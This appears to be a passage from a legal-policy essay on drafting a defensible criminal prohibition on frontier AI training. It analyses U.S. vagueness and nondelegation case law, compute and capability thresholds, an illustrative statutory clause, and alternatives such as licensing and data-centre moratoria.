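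The incidents involving OpenAI's agents have made the Commission more forceful. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Even a recall would only take a model away from European customers, and the developer could go on training its successor.

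National authorities enforce many of the other rules, and they have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Authorities could easily interpret "reasonable and adequate" differently. The amendment reduces that risk by giving the AI Office sole power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office must send such a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, and must publish the decision. Over time, those decisions could supply the kind of guidance the courts relied on in *Kokkinakis* and *Cantoni*, but the first companies to be ruled against would not have had that guidance.

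A company that considers one of these definitions too vague would struggle to challenge the act directly. EU law generally lets private parties seek the annulment of legislation only if it affects them individually, and the deadline is about two months after publication. The company could instead argue that the definition is too vague when it appeals against a fine or a designation, or ask a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, as happened in *Intertanko*. A ruling from that court is probably years away, since the AI Office has been able to fine model developers for only four months and the nudification ban is only days old.

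## Can an agency keep the definition current?

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its 10^25 threshold as algorithms and chips improve. American legislatures have been more reluctant to let an agency change such a threshold. They would have good reason to hesitate under a criminal ban, since each change would alter what people can go to prison for.

A number fixed in a statute goes out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Cheaper computing could similarly push more ordinary models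 over a training threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it. A phrase such as "models that seriously threaten public safety" would last much longer, but developers could not tell what it covered.

The usual compromise is for the legislature to state a principle and an agency to publish the exact criteria. President Biden's 2023 executive order worked this way. It described the models it covered in general terms, directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

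Having an agency set the definition can solve the vagueness problem, because a phrase too vague to define a crime may be clear enough to instruct an agency. In *Cohen Grocery*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices. During the Second World War, Congress told a Price Administrator to set "fair and equitable" maximum prices and made it a crime to exceed them. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld convictions for selling beef above the maximum. Although "fair and equitable" is no more exact than "unjust or unreasonable", the beef sellers could look up the maximum price.

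### Crimes that an agency defines

The Constitution gives Congress the federal power to legislate, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. The doctrine has rarely stopped agencies from filling in the details of crimes. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), prosecutors charged two men with grazing sheep in a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. The Supreme Court allowed the charges because Congress itself had made it a crime to break the rules and had set the penalty.

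The closest precedent for letting an agency update the definition of prohibited AI training is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Adding a drug to the federal list of controlled substances took six to 12 months, so chemists evaded the law by selling slightly altered drugs that were not yet listed. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, after 30 days' published notice, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing lasted a year, with a possible six-month extension. While a temporary order covered a drug called Euphoria, agents found a working laboratory for making it in Daniel and Lyrissa Touby's home.

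The Toubys argued that Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when the agency's rules define crimes. The Court said its earlier cases were unclear on this, but it left the question open because the drug law would pass even a stricter test. The law required the Attorney General to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. To put a drug in the most restricted class, he also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safe use under medical supervision.

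The Toubys also objected that the same official both listed drugs and prosecuted people for making them. The Court replied that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided between the branches, not within one. Congress could therefore let one department set an AI threshold and enforce it. The drug law barred direct court review of a temporary order, but the Court agreed with the government that a defendant could still challenge the order at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a separate opinion, thought the Constitution required that defendants be able to do so. An AI statute should expressly allow such a challenge.

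The question that *Touby* left open arose again when Gregory Pheasant was charged with riding a dirt bike without a taillight, allegedly at night on federal land in Nevada. Congress had told the Interior Department to manage such land for many uses and to prevent "undue degradation", and had made it a crime to break the department's regulations knowingly and wilfully. A trial judge dismissed the charge, but a Ninth Circuit panel reinstated it in *USA v. Pheasant* (Miller, 2025). Judge Bumatay, dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, thought the court should have demanded more from Congress before letting the executive define a crime.

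On December 7, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Pheasant's appeal. Reason's *SCOTUS Passes on Another Nondelegation Case; Gorsuch Dissents* (2026) notes that only Justice Gorsuch recorded a dissent, although 19 states had asked the Court to take the case. Gorsuch was troubled that the officials who write these criminal rules also choose whom to charge under them. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so developers can still argue that crimes need stricter guidance. JD Supra's *The White Collar Appeal* describes the Ninth Circuit dissents as a roadmap for challenging any crime that depends on an agency's regulation.

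### How much guidance Congress has to give

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) confirmed by six votes to three that Congress need only give an agency an "intelligible principle", which means making clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power. The Court has struck down statutes under this nondelegation doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935.

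The case concerned money that the Federal Communications Commission collects from phone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute describes the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the commission must redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the commission redefine the programme however it liked. The Court disagreed because the criteria stay the same as technology changes. The commission may subsidise only services that are essential, widely used and affordable.

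An AI statute could follow that pattern. It might tell an agency to set the compute threshold at the smallest amount a developer would need, using known methods, to train a model that meets a stated test for designing pathogens or breaking into power grids. The agency would revise the threshold as methods improved, but it could not change the dangers Congress had specified. An instruction to set the threshold "as the public interest requires" would be riskier. The Court has upheld similar words when the rest of the statute made their meaning clearer, but it requires more guidance for rules that affect the whole economy, as a training ban could well do, than for narrow technical ones.

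Putting numbers in the statute would not be enough. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* wanted Congress to cap the money, and the Court pointed out that a $5 trillion cap would restrain nobody. Similarly, a law that let an agency choose any threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 FLOP would have exact limits but leave the whole policy to the agency.

### Who decides what the statute means

An agency also needs authority for the particular line it draws. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

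*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small, but a court deferred to the department. Today a judge would probably choose between the two readings without deferring to the department. If Congress banned "superintelligence" and an agency defined it as any model above 10^26 FLOP, a court might reject that definition. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never deferred to the government's reading of a criminal statute, so prosecutors could not have counted on deference even before *Loper Bright*.

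Congress can avoid much of this trouble by expressly giving the agency power to define the term. A court would then ask whether the agency had stayed within that power. The statute's wording matters because authority to update a compute threshold might not extend to replacing it with a capability test.

The major questions doctrine makes it harder for an agency to defend extending the definition. Courts do not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so. Suppose an agency has used a compute threshold for ten years when someone invents a method that produces very capable models with little computing. If the agency responds by adding a capability test, companies could argue that Congress never clearly authorised one. Congress could prevent this argument by listing the kinds of test the agency may adopt.

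The government might answer that AI is a matter of national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in his *Consumers' Research* concurrence that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and that the nondelegation doctrine also plays a smaller role there. But no other justice joined that concurrence, and a ban on training models in the United States for American customers looks at least partly like domestic regulation.

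### Four ways to move the line

American lawmakers and commentators have suggested several procedures for updating the definition of an advanced model. All were meant for laws that impose duties on developers, but a criminal ban could use any of them.

| Measure | Who changes the line | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A California agency, by regulation | Two operation counts, but not the cost minimums |
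| SB 53 (in force) | The California legislature, after a yearly review by a state department | Anything in the definitions |
| S. 2938 (not enacted) | The Energy Secretary proposes and Congress approves | The definition of an "advanced" system, but not that of superintelligence |
| Maldonado's proposal | A federal AI testing centre | The capabilities that define a frontier model |

SB 1047 would have allowed fairly quick changes while still giving developers a number to check. If the agency was late, the original counts would have stayed in force until it adopted new ones. But the agency's power was limited because a model also had to meet the $100 million cost test, which only the legislature could change. If the price of computing fell so that 2 × 10^26 operations cost $100 million, lowering the count to 10^25 would not cover any more models trained from scratch. The federal nondelegation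 doctrine does not apply to a state agency, but state constitutions have their own limits on delegation.

SB 53 carries almost no delegation risk because the legislature makes every change. Developers get plenty of warning, since they can read the department's recommendations and follow the bill. But the process is slow. If a review and a new statute together take 18 months, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start will need about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end.

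The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 lets the Secretary propose a completely new definition by rule, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs both chambers and normally the president's signature, so this is hardly faster than passing a statute, though it would be hard to argue that the Secretary had made the law alone. Congress could shorten the process by requiring itself to vote within, say, 60 days. The bill itself has moved slowly. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that it was still in committee almost six months after its introduction.

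Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. The agency would consult companies, which is permissible. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's calculations because the commission kept the final say.

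Maldonado's approach would follow the technology most closely, and an agency with the right powers could act quickly. But it would give the least notice under a training ban, because a developer would have to predict both what its model could do and how the centre would revise the definition before training ended. Publishing the tests and pass marks would make the definition somewhat clearer, but the developer still wouldn't know how the finished model would score. The legal risk is also higher, because a court might accept "capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk" as an intelligible principle for safety reports but want something more definite for a felony.

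### Publishing the change before it binds

People don't have fair notice of a new line until they can read it. Federal law generally forbids an agency to hold someone to a rule it was required to publish but didn't, unless the person actually knew about the rule. That protection would have covered the situation that worried Judge Easterbrook in *Pulungan* if the State Department had been required to publish its ruling on riflescopes.

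For most binding rules, a federal agency must publish a proposal, take and respond to comments, publish the final version, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department skipped the 30-day wait for one of its chip rules in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the process by statute.

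Acting quickly is useful if the agency has just learned that smaller models can help design a pathogen. But even the drug law in *Touby*, written for imminent hazards, required 30 days' notice. If a criminal threshold changed overnight, engineers would have little chance to obey it, particularly if their training run was already close to the new limit.

### Runs already under way

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a company starts a 90-day training run that will use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 a day. On day 10 the agency publishes a final rule that lowers the limit to 5 × 10^25 from day 40. The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were legal when someone did them, so the company can't be punished for the training it did before day 40. But it can be punished if it continues past day 50, when its total exceeds the new limit. By then it has had 40 days' warning, but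 if the whole run costs $90 million, it has already spent $50 million on a model it can't legally finish.

If the rule takes effect on day 60 instead, the total is already 6 × 10^25. The company then needs to know whether the rule forbids continuing this run or only starting a new one of that size, and whether it may keep the half-trained model. The ex post facto clause would give the company little help in keeping the model. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man sued to recover liquor that a Georgia sheriff had seized from his home. He had bought it legally before the state banned possession, but the Supreme Court let the state destroy it, reasoning that the law applied to keeping the liquor after the ban began.

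The simplest transition rule applies the limit in force when the run started. SB 1047's cost test did something similar, using the price of computing at the start of training. But companies would rush to start large runs as soon as the agency proposed a lower limit. A statute could reduce the rush by protecting only runs that began before the proposal, and only up to a total the company had registered in advance.

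Supporters of a ban would object that this lets companies finish the models that led the agency to lower the limit. The objection is strong if the danger is new and serious. The statute could therefore let the agency order a company to stop a particular run, for a limited time and with a quick appeal, while keeping the partly trained weights in secure storage. The company would know exactly what the order forbade.

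Raising the limit would not excuse earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for breaking a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked. Congress would have to legislate if it wanted a more lenient rule for developers.

### Guidance and vague statutes

Sometimes a legislature passes a vague ban without giving any agency power to define its terms. An agency can still publish guidance, but it isn't binding in the way a regulation can be. For example, S. 5493 covers systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. If Congress authorised the new AI department to define the phrase, and the department set the threshold at doubling the speed of research under a stated test, courts would normally apply that figure. If the department only published the figure as its opinion, a judge could read the phrase differently.

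Agency guidance may still help the statute survive a vagueness challenge. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court said that a federal court hearing a facial vagueness challenge to a state law must consider any narrower reading that a state court or enforcement agency has offered. But the agency can withdraw its reading, and that reading may not bind other prosecutors, as in *Curry*. Under *Kolender*, the legislature must still supply minimal guidelines itself.

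An agency is even less able to repair a statute that delegates too much power. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to use only part of the power it received, so Congress has to put the limits in the statute.

For individual developers, guidance is most useful as a defence. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company accused of polluting a river said that the government's regulations had led it to believe its discharges were legal. The Court held that the company should have had a chance to prove this. A developer that stayed below the AI department's published figure could make the same argument if prosecutors later took a stricter view. A developer that exceeded the figure could still argue that the statute itself did not give fair notice of the limit.

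## What would a defensible prohibition say?

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, but they can test it during training and stop if the results are bad. A criminal ban is therefore easier to defend if the offence is continuing to train after a bad test result, because nobody would then be imprisoned for failing to predict that result. The illustrative clause developed below follows that idea. Nobody has introduced it as a bill, and a legislature would have to justify its own figures.

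### The forbidden act and the compute line

> *Illustrative clause, sections 1 and 2*
>
> 1. No person may (a) continue or fund a covered run more than 24 hours after learning that the model has reached a prohibited result; (b) continue a covered run past a required test without having the test done; or (c) start, continue or fund a run of any size that trains a listed model further, or that trains another model on outputs collected from a listed model for that purpose.
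>
> 2. A run is covered if the planned or actual computing for training the model exceeds 10^25 operations, or if the part used on biological sequence data exceeds 10^23. Only what Schedule A specifies counts towards these totals.

Starting, continuing and funding a training run are dated events in a company's logs or accounts. The bans in the fetal "experimentation" cases gave doctors no such event to look for, whereas the ban that the court upheld in *Curry* used verbs like "acquire". The law should still define "fund" as paying for a particular run. Otherwise, a pension fund that owns shares in the developer might not know whether it is committing a crime.

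The 10^25 threshold only determines who has to test. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) recommend this arrangement to California's policymakers, with compute as an "initial filter" and capability tests as a complement. They add that developers' compute totals usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most will know which side of a threshold they are on. A company close to the threshold can register and test anyway, so uncertainty about how to count compute costs it some testing fees. Under a flat ban on large training runs, it could lose the model because of the same uncertainty.

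President Biden's order also set a lower threshold for biology, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could have avoided it by adding enough newspaper articles to the training data. Section 2 counts only the training operations performed on genetic and protein sequences, so adding other text does not change the count.

Schedule A could start from the European Commission's counting rules, with one change. It should count the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic data for its own model, even if the developer publishes the data first. The last sentence of section 2 settles doubts in the developer's favour, unlike the open-ended "shall include" in California's SB 53. As a result, some computing will escape the count until someone amends the schedule.

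### Published tests and the duty to stop

> *Illustrative clause, sections 3 to 6*
>
> 3. A model reaches a prohibited result when it meets the pass mark on any test in Schedule B. For each test, the schedule states the version, tools, time, number of attempts and pass mark. Changes to the schedule take effect 60 days after publication.
>
> 4. The developer must register a covered run before starting it. An approved tester must give the model every Schedule B test when its total reaches the line, each time the total grows by another quarter, and at the end of the run.
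>
> 5. After a prohibited result, the developer must stop the run within 24 hours, report the result within 72 hours and store the weights securely. It may resume training only to remove the ability, and only with the agency's written permission.
>
> 6. The agency must publish a list of models that have reached a prohibited result. A developer may appeal a listing to a court.

S. 5493 refers to the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. An entry in Schedule B might instead specify breaking into at least 12 of 20 simulated company networks, with a stated set of tools, eight hours for each network and no human help. The threshold is a little arbitrary, as any would be, since a model that breaks into 11 is legal. But nobody has to estimate the risk of an imagined attack, and having to make that kind of estimate helped make the clause in *Johnson* vague.

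The agency should publish the method and the pass mark but keep the 20 networks themselves secret, or companies could train their models on the answers. This secrecy differs from that of the ruling in *Pulungan* because the developer learns the result before it has to act on it.

The agency could add tests, but the statute would have to name the dangers to test for, such as attacks on power grids or help with designing pathogens. Otherwise, the statute would delegate too much to the agency.

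Unlike S. 5493, the clause does not ban possession, so a company that discovers a forbidden ability in a model can legally store the model. But it also does not cover any copy that people have already downloaded.

It depends heavily on the quality of the tests, too. Poor tests would make the law less useful, but they wouldn't make it vague.

### Split runs and *Ratzlaf*

> *Illustrative clause, sections 7 and 8*
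>
> 7. A model's total includes all earlier training of the same weights, the totals of any models merged into it, and all runs that two or more persons have agreed to combine. Merging models counts as a run.
>
> 8. No person may divide a run, or have someone else do part of it, for the purpose of keeping computing out of the total. Training a smaller model, or stopping below a line, does not violate this section.

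Any numerical threshold gives people a reason to split a large transaction into smaller ones that fall below it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how a law against such splitting can apply to people who have done nothing sinister.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. When he returned a week later to pay with $100,000 in cash, an official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check. Banks had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. Federal law forbade people to "structure" transactions to evade the banks' reports, and punished those who did so "willfully". The judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, and the jury convicted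 him.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four, holding that "willfully" required that knowledge. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the chance of a tax audit. The government's lawyer conceded that the owner could face prosecution. Other people might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Treasury had considered requiring banks to tell customers about the ban but withdrew the proposal.

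Everyone could understand the $10,000 figure in *Ratzlaf*, so it was not a vagueness case. The problem was that people often stay below a threshold for ordinary reasons, and may not realise that their reason can make a lawful deposit a crime. Judges had been slow to see this. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, the appeals courts had all ruled the same way until one disagreed in 1993.

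Congress responded by deleting "willful" from the structuring law, as Victor Williams recounts in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors then had to prove only that a person meant to avoid the report, so the owner with $9,500 could be prosecuted again. After complaints that small businesses were losing their savings, Congress in 2019 barred the tax agency from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from a crime or the owner was hiding a crime.

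An AI company that cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.5 × 10^24 to avoid the tests is in much the same position as that owner. But it has also trained a smaller model, which is presumably what Congress wanted. A bare ban on "evading" the threshold could make cutting the run a crime, so section 8 expressly permits it.

Section 7 addresses most splitting of training by adding the separate runs together. If a developer fine-tunes the same weights ten times, all ten runs count toward the total whatever the motive, so neither the developer nor a jury has to consider intent. Section 8 covers schemes that this addition would miss, such as paying a foreign laboratory to write millions of practice problems and post them online as if they were ordinary web pages.

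### Knowledge, penalties and ways to be sure

> *Illustrative clause, sections 9 to 12*
>
> 9. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. It is a crime only if a person with authority to stop or pay for the run violates section 1 or 8, knows the facts that make the conduct a violation, and knows that the law forbids it.
>
> 10. A developer does not violate section 1 by (a) continuing a run while every required test result is below its pass mark, even if someone later finds the ability, or (b) relying in good faith on a total calculated under Schedule A.
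>
> 11. The agency must rule within 30 days of a request on whether a planned run would be covered. The ruling binds the government, including prosecutors, and the agency must publish it without the developer's name.
>
> 12. If a court holds any test, line or section invalid, the rest remains in force. If no valid test remains, section 1(a) and (b) have no effect.

Requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the law normally makes convictions much harder. The difficulty would be smaller here, because the registration form and the tester's report could both quote section 1. An executive who had signed the form and received the report could hardly claim not to know the law.

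A student who fine-tunes a listed model at home would not have seen either document. Congress could require cloud companies to show the rule to customers who rent a lot of chips, although the Treasury decided against a similar requirement for banking. About 33 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days would perform 10^23 operations, so requiring notice at 30 chips would reach most people who might cross the biology line within three months.

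Supporters of S. 5493 would probably find section 9 too lenient, since their bill also punishes recklessness. Under the illustrative clause, a company that expected a dangerous result but hoped to avoid it would commit no crime until it got that result. This weakens deterrence before the first test. After that test, the clause is strict, because an executive who knowingly skips a required test is as guilty as one who ignores a bad result.

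The civil penalty has no knowledge requirement, so it would also apply to careless companies. It leaves out dissolution because a court might well require the statute to be as clear as a criminal law before letting the government close a company.

The safe harbour in section 10 gives companies a reason to test thoroughly. Its second half protects a developer whose honest count turns out slightly low. A developer can learn from an advance ruling under section 11 whether its run will be covered, but not how the model will score. It matters that the ruling binds prosecutors, because the court in *Curry* gave little weight to informal assurances that future prosecutors could disregard.

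The second sentence of section 12 is easy to overlook, but it matters because the tests narrow the ban. If a court applied a plain severability clause, struck out every test and enforced the rest, someone might argue that all runs above 10^25 were now illegal, although Congress had voted only to have them tested. A legislature could choose that outcome as a fallback, and the rule would be clear, but the statute should say so.

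### Five cases

The table applies the clause to five projects.

| Project | Result | Could the developer know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot trained with 9.7 × 10^24 operations | Legal, with no tests required | Yes, by keeping a running count |
| A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations on answers from a parent that took 2 × 10^26, and equally able | Legal unless the parent is on the list | Yes, by checking the list |
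| A biology model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens of genetic and protein sequences | Covered, and legal if it stays below the pass marks | It could know that it had to test, but not the score |
| A programming model planned at 5 × 10^25 operations that unexpectedly reaches the hacking mark | Legal up to the test result, illegal to continue more than 24 hours after it | Not when it started, but before it committed any offence |
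| Three firms that each train a copy of one model with 6 × 10^24 operations, then average the weights | Covered as one run of 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes, if they agreed to combine the copies |

The chatbot is the simplest case. The developer can tell in advance that it will have to register and test if later updates take the chatbot's total above the threshold.

For a distilled model, the clause relies heavily on the parent's tests. If the parent passed and the smaller model is no more capable, no forbidden ability has spread. But suppose the developer then adds a month of hacking exercises, and the smaller model breaks into 13 networks. Its total training compute is still below the 10^25 threshold, so nobody has to test it. The agency can test a published copy and list the model, which bars further training, but by then people may have downloaded it thousands of times. This is probably the largest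 gap in the clause, and Congress could close it only by lowering the threshold or requiring far more people to test.

Training the biology model takes 6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the special threshold. That would take 42 H100s about 12 weeks at 40% of peak speed, so a university laboratory could rent the chips to do it. The laboratory can calculate the total before training starts, and the penalty it risks is losing the work, not having its staff sent to prison.

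The programming company runs its first test at 10^25 operations and its sixth at about 3.05 × 10^25, when the model breaks into 13 networks. The model may have gained this ability well before the sixth test, at any point after the fifth at 2.44 × 10^25, but nobody is liable for that interval. If the whole run would have cost $50 million, the company has spent about $30 million on a model it can't finish unless it removes the ability. This is a heavy loss for an honest developer, but a vagueness challenge would still be difficult because the company knew about the tests from the start.

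The case of the three firms reveals a drafting fault. Section 4 requires a test of "the model" once their combined total reaches 10^25 operations, when each copy has used about 3.3 × 10^24, but no combined model exists yet. A firm could fairly complain that it didn't know which weights to test. Averaging weights takes hardly any computing, so the clause should require the firms to test a trial merge. The clause would also have to treat a supplier differently from a partner. A fourth company that sold the firms chip time without knowing their plan would commit no crime, because it would not know the facts.

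### Banning unlicensed training

Congress could instead forbid unlicensed training runs above a compute threshold. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. The charters in S. 5493 are a version of this idea.

Developers would know exactly when they needed a licence but perhaps not whether they could get one. If officials could refuse any training run they thought unsafe, the licensing standard would be vague even though the crime was clearly defined. Courts usually accept looser wording in licensing standards than in criminal laws. They would be much stricter if training counted as speech, because the Supreme Court held in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) that permits for protest marches must depend on "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

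*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, alleges that the Trump administration already does something similar with finished models, regularly preventing their release on "unspecified criteria". A company in that position knows it needs approval but can't tell how to get it.

Critics object to licensing from opposite directions. Policy analyst Dean Ball's model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, declares ordinary liability law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure". Scher and colleagues want an international halt, and argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. If they are right, Congress could write a clear licensing standard, but not one that reliably separates safe training runs from unsafe ones.

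### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could also apply to the largest developers, whatever they train. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach over laws that target particular models or uses. Ball's model statute requires a safety framework from any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months, including spending by affiliates. It treats a 25% voting stake as control, a threshold that would also be useful for deciding when to treat separate firms as one.

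The duty starts 120 days after the company's audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold, so a company is unlikely to be taken by surprise. It is less clear which spending counts. Ball includes only money that goes mainly to "frontier AI research and development", which he defines partly by a "foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human cognition. If a company has spent $800 million on chatbots and $400 million on vision systems for warehouse robots, it has crossed $1 billion only if the vision systems count, and that depends on a comparison with human abilities much like the one in S. 5493.

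An entity test would also leave open the main question for a training ban, which is what developers may not train, because it identifies only who must obey. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones for now, because they think compute best combines a clear measure with a link to risk. A small firm that distilled a dangerous model for $20 million would be far below Ball's spending threshold.

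Another entity-based proposal would have the industry write the rules. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body that would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The Cato Institute discusses FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States, as a precedent. Engineers on such a body might write more precise tests than Congress could. But they would also be writing rules for their competitors, so a criminal law that relied on those rules would be legally safer if a government agency had the final say.

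### Restricting data centres

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Sanders cited human safety as well as jobs, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the moratorium as a "reasonable pause". The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to pass either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

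Part of the definition is clear, and an electrician could check whether a site meets it. It covers a site with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity or peak load, if its equipment can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. But the bill also covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", and doesn't define that phrase.

A site just under 20 megawatts could power roughly 14,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks, which is surely "at scale". It is less clear whether a university's 200 chips would meet that description. "Upgrading" is uncertain too, since a technician who replaces a broken chip with a newer model has arguably upgraded the site. The drafters could remove the doubt about "at scale" by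 deleting the alternative test.

The end of the moratorium in S. 4214 is clearer than the end of the pause in S. 5493, which depends on when a new department is fully staffed. S. 4214 lists demanding conditions, including that AI products not threaten "the future of humanity", but it also requires a later law to end the moratorium expressly, so builders would not have to judge for themselves whether the conditions had been met.

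Under this approach, the vague terms would describe construction rather than software, and judges and companies have far more experience with construction. But the law would restrict training less directly. A company could keep training in its existing data centres, and better algorithms would let it train more capable models there each year.

### Amodei's power to block training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wants legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself and the overall pace of progress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that under the proposal the government could block the release or internal training of a frontier model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei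 adds that these decisions need a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

"Unacceptable risk" would be a poor definition of a crime, for much the same reason that "unjust or unreasonable" was a poor definition of illegal prices in *Cohen Grocery*. It works better as an instruction to an agency. If the agency orders a company to stop a named training run, and only disobeying the order is an offence, the company knows what it must not do. It is still uncertain before the order, when it is deciding whether to spend money on the run. A fair process would reduce that uncertainty only if the agency also published the standard it applied.

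In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Michael Parekh (2026) describes the combined proposals as close to a licence to train. He reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, administered by a qualified agency, to caps on companies' research computing. The illustrative clause could be one way to implement this, with Schedule B setting the thresholds.

Amodei would also make companies wait before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the next one. The legally required wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The number of days is clear, but "significantly greater" is vague in the same way as "greatly accelerate" in S. 5493.

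Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports keeping state laws and liability alongside federal rules, as Amodei suggests, but regards even Anthropic's best safety practices as "woefully inadequate". Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what "pacing" AI means, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out the mechanisms first.

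In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes a cap on total risk as the ideal, such as forbidding any company to incur more than a 1% existential risk per month (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group concedes that risk assessment is subjective, so the government could abuse the rule or apply it incompetently. The rule would be unworkable as a criminal law, because two careful assessors might put the same company's monthly risk at 0.5% and 2%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

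Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule is much easier to follow than one based on "significantly greater capabilities", because a company only has to check a date. But the company would still have to determine when training ended for a model that it updates every month, and auditors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming.
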